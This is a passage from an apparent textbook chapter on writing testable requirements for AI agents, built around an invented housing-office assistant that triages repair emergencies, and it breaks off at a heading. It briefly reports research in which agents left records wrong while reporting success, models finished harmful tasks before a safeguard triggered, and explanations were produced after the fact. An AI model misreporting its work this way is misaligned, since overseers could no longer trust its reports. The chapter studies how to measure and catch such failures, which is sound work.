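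They want engineers to settle in advance when an agent may carry on, when it must become more cautious, and when a human takes over. Engineers first hold workshops to ask how the system could succeed at its task and still do harm. For each case they write down the situation, what the agent did, what happened, what else it could have done, and how that would have turned out. In the invented housing office, a tenant might write on Friday night about "a funny smell near the cooker". The assistant books a routine visit for Thursday, and the gas leaks all weekend. If it had passed the case to the duty officer, someone could have come that night.

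The next step is to turn such judgments into thresholds. The agent monitors two signals. *Surprise* is on if something happens that the goal model did not anticipate, and off otherwise. *Regret* is a number between 0 and 1:

regret = min(1, P × S / T)

P grows exponentially with the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user. S is higher if the user responds slowly, refuses or gives up. T measures the user's trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as regret grows. With the default settings, the agent must interrupt its work or switch to a safe mode once regret reaches 0.6, and must hand over to a human at a higher, critical value. Surprise alone only makes the agent more careful.

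Almohammadi and colleagues work through the case of a care-home resident who takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication prompt instead of the expected 5. Regret is 0.27 after two prompts and 0.56 after five. The agent still does not have to stop at 0.56, but it would under the threshold of 0.4 that they suggest for life-critical uses. Writing the threshold down lets engineers debate it before anyone installs the agent. But despite its name, the regret formula measures how much the agent is annoying the user, and does not compare what the agent did with what it could have done.

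The main results come from 100 simulations of 100 steps each, with randomly generated user behaviour. When the simulated sensor froze, the full method never failed silently, while a version that relied on surprise alone did so in 96% of runs. The full method detected the risk after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 for the surprise-only version. But a frozen sensor produces no surprising readings, so the surprise-only version had little chance of detecting the risk, and the simulated users' resistance fed directly into the regret score. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they provide little evidence about whether it would protect a resident.

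Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the method to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 scenarios in which someone asks an agent to do something harmful. It helped only two of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of the scenarios by itself and 90.9% with the method, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 95.5% to 100%, though the researchers give conflicting accounts of how they graded GPT-OSS-120B. The other five models refused fewer than 7% of the scenarios by themselves, and the method changed their rates by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers' explanation is that these models finish the harmful task before regret reaches the threshold.

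The same problem would arise with the invented assistant. It misfiles a gas leak in a single step, so there is no series of prompts to count in the score, and the workshop would be more useful to the office than the formula.

### Stating the operating conditions

No system works in all circumstances, so a requirement has to state the operating conditions under which the system must work properly. The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. They can include weather, places, times of day and road features.

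An obstacle may lie inside or outside these conditions, which affects how a manufacturer can deal with it. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish two obstacles for their automated braking system that might both appear in a test report as a missed pedestrian. One is bad weather, which breaks the assumption that the camera can see. The other is a child who is too small for the system to detect, even in clear weather when that assumption holds. A manufacturer could respond to the weather by restricting when the system may drive, but it can't keep children off the streets, so the system has to get better at detecting them.

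The invented office could limit the assistant to written requests in English. If one request in ten comes in another language, some part of the system has to recognise these requests, and staff must read 4,000 of them a year, about 11 a day. Leaving a condition out of the scope is legitimate only if somebody handles the cases it excludes. If nobody mentions the condition at all, the assistant will still receive those requests and handle them in a way nobody specified.

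Engineers often describe operating conditions with a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and the values each property can take. For a railway, the list might include the type of line, the sharpness of the curves, and the state and distance of each signal. Each combination of values describes a kind of situation to test.

Such a list doesn't show how common each situation is. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes adding probabilities and gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the accuracy would be 90.7%. A customer's requirement of "90% accuracy"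 is not definite until both sides agree on the mix of cats and dogs. Wiesbrock therefore suggests using the probability model as a requirements document.

Filling in a probability for every combination by hand would be impractical. With ten kinds of fault, five languages, three lengths of message, four seasons, and day or night, the invented office already has 1,200 combinations, more than its 800 emergencies a year. In Wiesbrock's method, people state how common each value is by itself and describe the main connections, for instance that frozen pipes are more common on cold nights. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.

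The model also allows requirements for particular groups. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may miss at most one person in 100 million on the track. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million, so if the groups are equally large, the average miss rate is about at the limit. The requirement should therefore apply to each group separately. The invented office could likewise apply its requirements separately to tenants who write in a second language.

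The proposal has limits that matter more for text than for railways. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing situations until the system was equally likely to fail anywhere within each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none. That argument is convincing for estimating an average but less so for a rare emergency, because a situation missing from the list gets no probability and no tests. A representative sample would also contain few emergencies, only about 20 in 1,000 requests, so the office would have to test extra ones and then weight the results to reflect how often emergencies actually occur.

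### Choosing what to measure

A precise measure can still be a poor proxy for what people care about. Almohammadi and colleagues judged most of their seven models by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". They counted a model as complying with a harmful request if it replied that it lacked the necessary tools, so its score could make it look less safe than it was. They also reported no false alarms in their simulations, but they counted an alarm as false only if regret was below the threshold. An alarm in a safe situation did not count as false if regret was above the threshold.

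The invented office can make a similar mistake with a measure that looks sensible. Suppose its contract requires the assistant to find 98% of emergencies. The assistant finds 784 of the 800, but it also marks 5% of the 39,200 routine requests, or 1,960, as emergencies. The contractors then get 2,744 urgent bookings a year, and only 29% of them are real emergencies.

The crews can make 1,500 urgent visits a year, or about 4.1 a day, but they receive about 7.5 bookings a day. If they take these in order, the queue grows by 3.4 a day. By the end of the second day, a new booking waits more than 24 hours. After a month there are about 100 bookings in the queue, which is 25 days' work. The assistant still meets its detection requirement throughout, but almost every tenant with a burst pipe waits too long.

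A supplier's test could easily hide the problem. On a test set of 1,000 emergencies and 1,000 routine requests, the same assistant would raise 980 true alarms and 50 false ones. About 95% of its alarms would be real, so a buyer might reasonably conclude that false alarms were rare.

The mistake was to measure the assistant's share of the work without checking how much the next person in the chain could handle. D3, the assumption that a contractor arrives within 20 hours of a booking, was true only for a limited number of bookings, so the office should add "provided there are no more than four urgent bookings a day". This condition determines the limit on false alarms. After 784 real emergencies, the crews have room for 716 other visits, which is 1.8% of the routine requests. That assumes bookings arrive evenly, but pipes tend to burst in the same cold week. At 1%, there would be 392 false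 alarms and 1,176 visits in all, leaving some capacity for weeks with more emergencies.

If the assistant can't find 98% of emergencies with so few false alarms, the office could pay for more crews or have the duty officer ring the tenant before booking a crew. At ten minutes each, 7.5 calls a day take about an hour and a quarter. The calls are probably cheaper than another crew, provided the officer still takes each alarm seriously when seven in ten are false. The office could also accept a lower detection rate. It needs to know how many more emergencies it would miss before it chooses a threshold and decides how many test cases it needs.

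Whichever option it takes, it should keep measuring the time from each request to the visit. It can't identify late visits from the detection and false-alarm rates, although those rates can help to explain them.

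## Writing testable requirements for behaviour that varies

After choosing what to measure, the invented housing office has to write requirements that a supplier can agree to and a tester can check. Suppose its first draft reads, "The assistant shall identify emergencies accurately." The supplier could argue that 95% accuracy meets this requirement, but an assistant that marks every request as routine would classify 98% of requests correctly and miss every emergency.

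Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, the conditions in which it should hold, and evidence. The draft has none of these. Because the assistant's behaviour varies, the office also has to state how often it may fail and how much testing is needed to show whether it stays within that limit.

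### Rewriting the requirement part by part

The draft needs operating conditions. The office has already limited the assistant to written requests in English, so it adds that limit. It lists the versions of the model, the model's instructions and the booking software as well. Pan and colleagues also ask for results from the exact configuration in use.

The word "identify" does not specify what the assistant must do. The assistant might tell a tenant that help is on its way but book a routine visit. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave language models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim for a simulated customer. A program judged each attempt mainly by the records it left, and failed it if any change was wrong, missing or unwanted. On average, 10.3% of a model's failures involved changing the records but leaving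 them in the wrong state, and a model could do this while reporting success. The invented office should therefore define the behaviour by what is in the booking system after 10 minutes, whatever the assistant has told the tenant.

The measure is the share of emergencies that the assistant misses. It excludes routine requests, so getting the easy 98% right doesn't improve the result. Setting the threshold means deciding how many tenants' emergencies the assistant may miss. A limit of 2% allows up to 16 a year. The objective still covers every emergency, so the office has to try to catch the missed ones by rereading requests the assistant marked as routine.

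With the remaining parts added, the requirement looks like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Written requests in English, sent by web form or email at any hour, with the named versions of the model, instructions and booking software |
| Behaviour | Within 10 minutes after an emergency request arrives, the assistant marks it as an emergency and books the on-call contractor, or passes it to the duty officer |
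| Measure | The share of emergency requests for which the assistant does neither (misses). Two duty officers decide separately which requests are emergencies, and a third settles disagreements |
| Threshold | Below 2% |
| Confidence | 95%, using test requests that the supplier has not seen |
| Number of runs | Three for each test request. A miss in any run counts as a miss |
| Subgroups | Separate results for each kind of fault and for tenants who write English as a second language |
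| Fallback | If the assistant has not acted after 10 minutes, or is switched off, fixed code sends the request to the duty officer |

The fallback covers cases where the assistant gives no answer. The threshold matters because the fallback can't catch a gas leak that the assistant confidently classifies as routine.

An assistant could still meet this requirement by passing every request to the duty officer, so the office needs two more limits. The assistant must raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of routine requests, so that the crews can handle the urgent bookings, and it must pass no more than 5% of all requests to staff (2,000 a year, or five or six a day).

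### Rates, limits, relations and handovers

A rate like this suits a judgment that nobody can reduce to a rule, unless even a single error is unacceptable. To show by sampling that an error happens less than once in a million requests, the invented office would need about three million requests without one, which is 75 years' worth.

It should instead write a limit that the system must never cross, and enforce it with fixed code. One such limit is "The assistant never moves or cancels another tenant's booking", and a tester can check the assistant's permissions in an afternoon.

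*4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) argues that a list of things an agent must not do should be one of its primary constraints. Their method turns this list into part of the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. They have tried it only in a preliminary pilot at a bank. A prohibition in a prompt can make a violation less likely, but the model may still ignore it. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its permissions as if nobody trusted it. A separate program that the agent can't switch off would check each action before it takes effect.

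Code can enforce a rule only in the cases it can detect. It can send every message containing the word "gas" to the duty officer, but it will miss one from a tenant who writes about a funny smell near the cooker. The office still depends on the model's judgment for messages like that, and therefore on how often the model recognises them.

Another kind of requirement compares two outputs. A request should get the same urgency if it is reworded or the tenant's name is changed. Nobody has to decide what the right urgency is, so the office can easily test thousands of messages. But an assistant that marks everything as routine would pass, so the office also needs to measure the miss rate. Before setting a threshold, it should run each original message twice. If the two runs give different urgencies for 2% of messages, the assistant will fail a requirement of 99% agreement on reworded messages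 even if the rewording has no effect.

The office can also require the assistant to hand over when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues count such a handover as reliable behaviour, as long as the system has detected that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. How much this requirement helps depends on whether the assistant is unsure about the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the model recognises 760 of the 800 emergencies by itself. To miss fewer than 16, it has to hand over at least 25 of the other 40. Handing over a random 5% of requests would catch about two of them.

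For most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks, confidence ratings were little help in telling right results from wrong ones. Engineers call the ability to tell them apart *discrimination*. It differs from *calibration*, which is how closely the ratings match the results. A well-calibrated assistant gets about 90% of requests right when it reports 90% confidence. An assistant that reports 90% confidence on every request, and gets 90% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't show anyone which cases to check. A handover requirement therefore needs good discrimination.

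### How many emergencies to test

Suppose an assistant misses exactly 2% of emergencies. The chance that it gets *n* test emergencies right in a row, if they are independent of each other, is 0.98ⁿ. The office wants such an assistant to pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

The office therefore needs 149 test emergencies without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 2%. If it allows one miss, it needs 236. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 without a miss. At 800 emergencies a year, the first test uses about ten weeks of emergencies and the last uses more than three and a half years of them.

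A small test makes it hard for a bad assistant to pass, but a good one will often fail too. An assistant that truly misses 1%, half the limit, passes the 149-case test only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁴⁹). Allowing more misses in a larger test makes the test fairer:

| Test emergencies | Misses allowed | Chance that an assistant missing 2% passes | Chance that an assistant missing 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
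| 149 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 236 | 1 | 5% | 32% |
| 970 | 12 | 5% | 82% |

The largest of these tests needs more emergencies than the office receives in a year. If the supplier bears the risk of failing, it will probably charge for that risk or ask for a looser threshold. It may be cheaper for the office to share the cost of collecting more cases, and both sides should agree on this before they sign the contract.

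Routine requests are much easier to collect. To show that fewer than 1% of them cause false alarms, the office can test 2,000 and allow at most 12 false alarms.

### Repeated runs

A requirement can also be that the system gets the same task right every time. *τ-bench* (2024), the study that introduced the airline tasks, proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If each run succeeds independently with a probability of 90%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

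To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With nine successes in ten runs, nine of the 45 ways to choose eight runs leave out the failure, so the estimate is 20%. This is well below 43%, but a task that truly succeeds 90% of the time will sometimes succeed in all ten runs and score 100%, and the estimates average 43% over many such tasks.

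Raising an overall success rate to the power k gives too low a figure for pass^k when some tasks are harder than others. If an agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its success rate and pass^8 are both 90%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result from the retail tasks in τ-bench, where GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single attempts and completed 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. Raising 61% to the eighth power gives only 2%. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time, whereas raising 66.5% to the twentieth power gives about 0.03%.

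Runs can also affect each other. If an agent's first attempt leaves a booking in the database, the second attempt starts from a different position. Li and colleagues therefore restored the database before every attempt. A similar problem arises if the invented office uses a second copy of the model to check the first. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If each copy misses 5% of emergencies and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25%, or two a year. If they miss the same emergencies, the total will still be 40 a year.

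For the same reason, repeated runs can't replace different test cases. Suppose the office runs 50 emergencies three times each and finds no miss in 150 runs. If the assistant treats a request the same way every time, the office has learned about only 50 requests. That shows only that the miss rate is below 5.8%, which isn't enough to pass the 149-case test. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, reports such consistency in one group of tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the same score for succeeding at least once in three attempts as for succeeding all three times, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. Li and colleagues allow for this consistency in their margins of error by treating the 20 attempts at a task as a single unit.

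Repeating runs still helps find unstable requests. If the assistant recognises a particular emergency four times out of five, one run has a 20% chance of exposing the problem and three runs have a 49% chance. The invented office's rule that any miss counts is strict, though. An assistant with a random 1% chance of missing each emergency would miss about 3% of them at least once in three runs, and would probably fail. If the office cares only about the number of misses in a year, it can use one run per request. If it wants requests like "water coming through the kitchen light" to work every time, it should keep the stricter rule and accept that the test needs more runs and is harder to pass.

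### Fairness, explainability and other qualities

Engineers call qualities such as fairness, explainability and ease of maintenance *non-functional requirements*. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, 2025) used interviews and a survey to show that practitioners consider these qualities important but have trouble defining and measuring them. Standard measures are scarce, and the right one depends on the field. It can also be unclear whether a requirement applies to the data, the model or the whole system. Habibullah proposes a five-step framework: choose the qualities that matter, define each one and the part of the system it covers, weigh the conflicts between them, decide how to measure them, and write them down using a template. Practitioners commented on the framework in interviews, but this was a preliminary check and doesn't show that the framework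 produces better systems.

For the invented office, "The assistant shall be fair" is as vague as "accurately". Suppose that 80 of the 800 emergencies come from tenants who write English as a second language. The assistant misses six of these and seven of the other 720. Its overall miss rate is 1.6%, which meets the threshold, but it misses 7.5% of emergencies in the smaller group and 1% in the larger one. The office could require a miss rate below 2% in each group. If the supplier meets this by making the assistant more cautious with unusual English, it will also raise more false alarms for those tenants, so the office has to decide whether that is acceptable.

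Averages can hide even larger differences. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32% of attempts overall, but in 69% of retail attempts and 8% of car insurance attempts.

Testing each group takes a long time. To show a miss rate below 2% for second-language writers, the office needs 149 emergencies from them, which would take nearly two years to collect. One year's 80 cases without a miss would show only that the rate is below 3.7%. The office could ask tenants to write extra test messages, but people may write differently when there is no real emergency. Adding groups also makes a good assistant more likely to fail. An assistant that misses only 0.1% of emergencies has an 86% chance of passing one 149-case test, but only a 47% chance of passing all five if there are five groups. For small groups, the office may have to accept a weaker threshold at first and tighten it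 as cases accumulate.

Explainability depends on who wants the explanation and why. Yu and Zhao describe a bank's agent that had all the relevant data and made no technical errors in its reasoning. When a manager asked why a region had reached only 80% of its target, the agent replied with more figures. Nobody had specified that an explanation should connect the result to its causes.

In the invented office, the duty officer needs to see quickly why the assistant passed on a case. The office could require the assistant to quote the words in the message that caused concern, and use code to check that they appear in the tenant's message. It could then measure whether officers who see the quotation judge the urgency correctly within a minute. This would show that the quotation is useful to officers, but not that the quoted words caused the assistant's decision. Pan and colleagues warn that a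 model can produce a fluent explanation after reaching its answer, and that a correct answer can follow from a bad argument.

### Probabilities in structured English

An English sentence can leave it unclear what a probability refers to. FRET, a free tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into logical formulas. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended the tool to handle probabilities. A sentence can have seven fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. The invented office might write:

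*whenever emergencyReceived Assistant shall with probability > 0.98 within 10 minutes satisfy handled*

The condition is that an emergency request has arrived, and the response is that the assistant has handled it. The sentence has no scope, so it applies at all times. With time in minutes, the formula is:

P≥1 [ G ( emergencyReceived ⇒ P>0.98 [ F≤10 handled ] ) ]

G means "at every moment from now on", and F≤10 means "at some moment in the next 10 minutes". P>0.98 means that whatever is in the brackets has a probability above 0.98. So the formula requires that, whenever an emergency request arrives, the assistant has a more than 98% chance of handling it within 10 minutes. The formula is written in PCTL*, a *temporal logic* (a logic for statements about time) that covers all the ways events could continue from a given moment and how likely each of them is.

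The position of the probability changes what the requirement means. Suppose it read, "With a probability of at least 98%, if a request reports an emergency, the assistant handles it." In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so this one is true for all 39,200 routine requests. An assistant that ignored all 800 emergencies would still meet the requirement, because the statement would be true for exactly 98% of requests. To avoid this, Mavridou and colleagues placed the probability after the condition, where it applies only to the response.

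They also distinguish "whenever" from "upon". If a home has no heating for a week, a requirement with "whenever" is triggered at every moment of that week, while one with "upon" is triggered only at the moment the heating fails.

To check the translations, the researchers generated more than 7,000 small random models of systems and, for each one, compared the formula's result with the one the English pattern should give. This showed that they had confused two similar operators, one of which imposed no constraint if a period of operation never ended. Logicians had written and read those formulas without noticing the mistake, so a housing office has good reason not to write its own formulas.

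The researchers then tried to express 391 existing requirements in the extended language and succeeded with 334 (85%), including all 21 from the aerospace company RTX for aircraft that taxi, take off and land autonomously. Most of the others needed timing that FRET doesn't support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The study shows that the language can express many requirements, but not that ordinary engineers make fewer mistakes with it. Even though the contact at RTX was an expert in formal logic, checking the 21 requirements together took about 30 hours of discussion.

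One of the RTX requirements also shows how human error can make the plain English and structured versions disagree. The plain English version requires detection "with probability greater than 0.99%", a threshold of less than one in a hundred, while the structured version has 0.9999. The tool translates structured English faithfully, but a person has to check that the structured version is what the customer meant.

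The formula requires a probability above 0.98 at *every* moment when an emergency arrives, but what that means for the invented office depends on how an engineer models the system. If the model treats all emergencies alike, an average of 99% is enough. If it distinguishes clear messages from muddled ones, the assistant has to exceed 98% on both. The office has to decide which requirement it wants, as it did with subgroups. It will also have to estimate the probabilities by testing, because nobody has a mathematical model of a language model from which a program could calculate them.

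### The prompt as a carrier of requirements

The supplier puts much of what it wants from the model into the prompt. The prompt might specify what counts as an emergency, which cases go to staff and how to address tenants. It always leaves things out, and the model fills the gaps in its own way.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models meet requirements that a prompt states or leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated some of the requirements, then used programs and a language model to check the outputs against both the stated and the unstated ones. In a sample, people agreed with the language model's checks 95.6% of the time.

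In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did well on requirements about format (70.7%) and poorly on those that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. Most of the invented office's requirements are conditional. A model is unlikely to treat a broken boiler as an emergency from October to April but not in July unless the requirement is stated.

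Correct guesses also did not always last. After a move to a newer version of a model, compliance with 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that a reader could skim. A team that had never written down "easy to skim" as a requirement would have had no test to reveal the change.

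Models followed requirements less reliably when the prompt stated many of them, so putting everything in the prompt is not a full remedy. They followed 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and that of Llama 3.3, a smaller model, to 79.7%. These averages don't show how often a single output met all 19 requirements, which for GPT-4o could be anywhere from 0% to 85% of the time. Two automatic methods for rewriting prompts, both guided by tests of each requirement, improved results by 4.8% on average. One worked by leaving out requirements that the model already met by default.

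The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may follow long instructions better. It also used artificial prompts and didn't observe developers at work. But its main advice doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements separate from the prompt and testing every requirement, including those the prompt doesn't mention, after each change to the prompt or the model. In the invented office, the contract would contain the list, and the supplier could change the prompt as long as the assistant still passed the tests.

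When the supplier changes the prompt, the office should compare the two versions on the same requests. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one version completes reliably and the other doesn't. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant reliable on 12 emergencies where it wasn't before, and unreliable on four where it was. If the change made no real difference, each of these 16 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 7.7% of the time. The new prompt may well be better, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Whatever the result, someone should also read the four emergencies that the assistant now handles unreliably.

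### Do precise numbers give false assurance?

A requirement such as "below 2% at 95% confidence" sounds scientific but can rest on assumptions that nobody has checked. A council that sees the figure may stop asking questions.

The calculation assumes that the duty officers' labels are right. If three of the 149 test emergencies are really routine and the assistant correctly files them as routine, the test records three misses and fails an assistant that made no mistakes. The test also can't measure a 2% miss rate if the officers disagree about one request in ten.

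The calculation also treats failures as independent, though real failures often come in clusters. Pan and colleagues studied how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simple statistical model assumed. When they allowed for this, the standard error rose to 1.6 points, and they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. Emergencies in the invented office would also cluster, because a storm can produce dozens of similar messages, which the assistant would tend to recognise or miss together.

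People also misread 95% confidence as a 95% chance that an assistant that passes the test is good enough. Suppose 100 assistants take the 149-case test, and 90 of them miss 3% of emergencies while the other 10 miss 0.5%. About one of the 90 passes, along with about five of the 10, so about one in six of those that pass misses too many emergencies. A supplier can also repeat the test until its assistant passes. With ten attempts on fresh sets of emergencies, an assistant that misses 2% has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The requirement should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least make the supplier report them all.

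A miss rate counts all misses equally, regardless of severity. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An assistant that misses 1% of emergencies is more dangerous than one that misses 2% if the first misses only gas leaks and the second misses only broken locks.

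But the word "accurately" depends on the same labels, covers storms and gas leaks no better, and makes these weaknesses harder to see. With a number, the manager can ask who labelled the cases, when the tenants wrote them and how many attempts the supplier made, and can refuse the assistant if the answers are poor. The office should report the result with its conditions, as in "no misses in 149 emergencies from last winter, none of them during a storm, on the supplier's second attempt", because a councillor is less likely to stop asking questions after reading that than after reading "98% accurate".

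## Requirements for deployment, operation and retirement

Most of the requirements in the previous section concern how the assistant handles a single message. The invented housing office also has to put the assistant into service, run it for years and eventually switch it off. The requirements for these stages apply as much to staff and the supplier as to the model. The office should write them before anyone starts building, because some of what they call for would be expensive or impossible to add later.

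### What an office cannot add later

Suppose the supplier changes the model on 1 December without telling anyone, and on 1 March a contractor's report reveals that the assistant is filing gas leaks as routine. If the system stored the model's version with every request, staff can see that the fault may go back to December and reread the 10,000 requests received since then, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. Without that record, nobody knows when the fault began, and staff may have to reread a whole year's requests, which takes 2,000 hours. A programmer could add the log in an afternoon, but it would not cover requests the system had already handled.

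The office can also lose the ability to return to the old process. Sending requests to the duty officer works as a fallback for a few at a time. If the assistant is off all day, the officer receives about 110 requests, which take five and a half hours to read, and would struggle to book a contractor within two hours for every emergency as well (D2). The people who used to read the requests could help, unless the office has let them go. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US National Eating Disorders Association had recently dismissed its hotline staff when activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. The association then stopped using the chatbot too.

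Rights over data depend on what the supplier agreed to before it received the data. If the supplier has trained a model on tenants' messages, deleting the files won't remove what the model learned from them. The office also needs the right to a usable copy of its own requests and their correct urgencies, so that it can test the next supplier's product.

### Two published lists

An office can check its draft against existing lists. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has 148 criteria, which apply either to one of three stages (discover, operate and retire) or throughout a system's life. Government agencies that adopt the standard must meet some of the criteria, including 17 of the 32 for the operate stage and all seven for the retire stage. The others are recommendations. All the criteria still apply when an agency buys a system from a supplier.

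Several criteria that matter most at the end of a system's life appear early in the list. Agencies must plan how to archive and destroy data while they are still arranging to collect it. Before they train a model, they must design ways for users to give feedback and for people to control the system.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 8183, follows the data through ten stages:

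1. idea conception
2. business requirements
3. data planning
4. data acquisition
5. data preparation
6. building a model
7. system deployment
8. system operation
9. data decommissioning
10. system decommissioning

The order is useful because planning comes before anyone acquires data. If a supplier stores several cities' messages together without marking which city each one came from, it can't later delete one city's messages. Writing the deletion requirement at stage 2 or 3, rather than at stage 9, would prevent this.

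Neither list is a set of requirements for a particular service. The invented office still has to decide who does what, and by when. Its draft might look like this, with invented figures that an auditor could nevertheless check:

| Stage | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Integration | Every booking reaches the on-call contractor's calendar within one minute, or fixed code alerts the duty officer |
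| Deployment | Staff training | Before their first shift with the assistant, duty officers judge 50 old requests without it and handle ten practice handovers |
| Deployment | Staged release | The assistant handles 5% of requests for four weeks, then 25% for four weeks, while staff also read each of these requests on arrival. The release stops if the assistant misses an emergency or loses a booking |
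| Deployment | Return to the earlier version | The owner can restore the previous model, instructions and software within an hour. The supplier keeps them available for six months |
| Operation | Records | For every request, the system stores the text, urgency, action, time and versions in use |
| Operation | Named owner | The head of repairs owns the assistant. The duty officer may switch it off at any hour without asking anyone |
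| Operation | Staff for handed-over cases | A second trained officer starts within an hour if more than five cases are waiting |
| Operation | Supplier changes | The supplier gives 90 days' notice before it changes or withdraws the model |
| Operation | Complaints and correction | A tenant who disputes the urgency of a request speaks within 30 minutes to someone who can change it |
| Operation | Cost limit | The owner gets a warning at 80% of the monthly budget. Requests still reach the assistant or staff after the budget runs out |
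| Retirement | Triggers | The owner decides within ten working days whether to retire the assistant if it fails a repeated acceptance test, its model is about to disappear, or it costs more in a year than staff would |
| Retirement | Replacement service | Trained staff can take over all requests within four hours, and rehearse this every three months |
| Retirement | Notice to users | Tenants, staff and contractors hear of a planned retirement 30 days ahead, and of an emergency shutdown the same day |
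| Retirement | Data and models | The supplier returns all requests and results in a common format, and deletes its copies within 30 days after the office has checked them. The office keeps the instructions and test cases |
| Retirement | Retained records | The office keeps decision records, test results and complaints for six years after the shutdown, in a form it can read without the supplier's software |
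| Retirement | Past wrong decisions | Within 60 days after anyone finds a fault, staff reread the requests it may have affected and contact every tenant whose emergency the assistant missed |

### Putting the assistant into service

A model can judge every message correctly and still fail once it is connected to other software. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends a test copy with the same settings and software as the live system. In the invented office, this would be a copy of the booking system with fictitious contractors, so that a mistake doesn't send anyone to the wrong flat.

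Australian agencies must train their staff regularly. They should also guard against people relying on the system too much, too little or not at all. A duty officer who trusts the assistant too much will skim the routine requests sampled for rereading, and one who trusts it too little may ignore its alarms. Having officers each judge 50 old requests without the assistant also gives the office a baseline of their unaided accuracy. If six officers repeat the exercise each year, their 300 judgments are enough for the office to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

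Agencies must also release a system in phases. The standard suggests either splitting the requests between the old and new arrangements or starting with some of the users. A random split lets the invented office compare the assistant with its staff on similar requests. Starting with one estate is easier to explain to tenants, but its boilers may be new and its wiring old, so the result might not apply to other estates.

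The early phases include too few emergencies to show that the assistant meets its 2% limit on missed emergencies. In four weeks, 5% of the requests include about three emergencies, and 25% include about 15. An assistant that misses one emergency in ten has a 15% chance of catching all 18, compared with 70% for one that misses 2%. The acceptance test therefore has to come before the phased release, which is meant to catch faults that appear only in live use, such as a calendar that rejects bookings after midnight. Staff need about 46 hours to read the roughly 920 requests in both phases.

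The stop condition is strict, since even an assistant that misses 1% of emergencies has a 17% chance of triggering it. But stopping only means that staff handle the requests while someone investigates. The office should write the condition down before anyone announces a launch date to the council.

All four of the Australian standard's criteria on reversing a release are recommendations, so agencies that follow it don't have to be able to return to the earlier version. An agency must have continuity plans that keep critical systems working through disruptions, but it could otherwise comply with a release that it can extend in steps but can't undo. The standard recommends that the system return automatically to the last stable version after certain serious failures, which the agency defines in advance, and that a person decide what to do after any others.

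Returning to an earlier version may be harder with a rented model, because the supplier may no longer run it, so the invented office asks for earlier versions to stay available for six months. Restoring the old software also doesn't correct bookings that the faulty version mishandled. A faulty version that runs for a weekend handles about 220 requests, and somebody has to go through them to find tenants who are still waiting.

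### Running it

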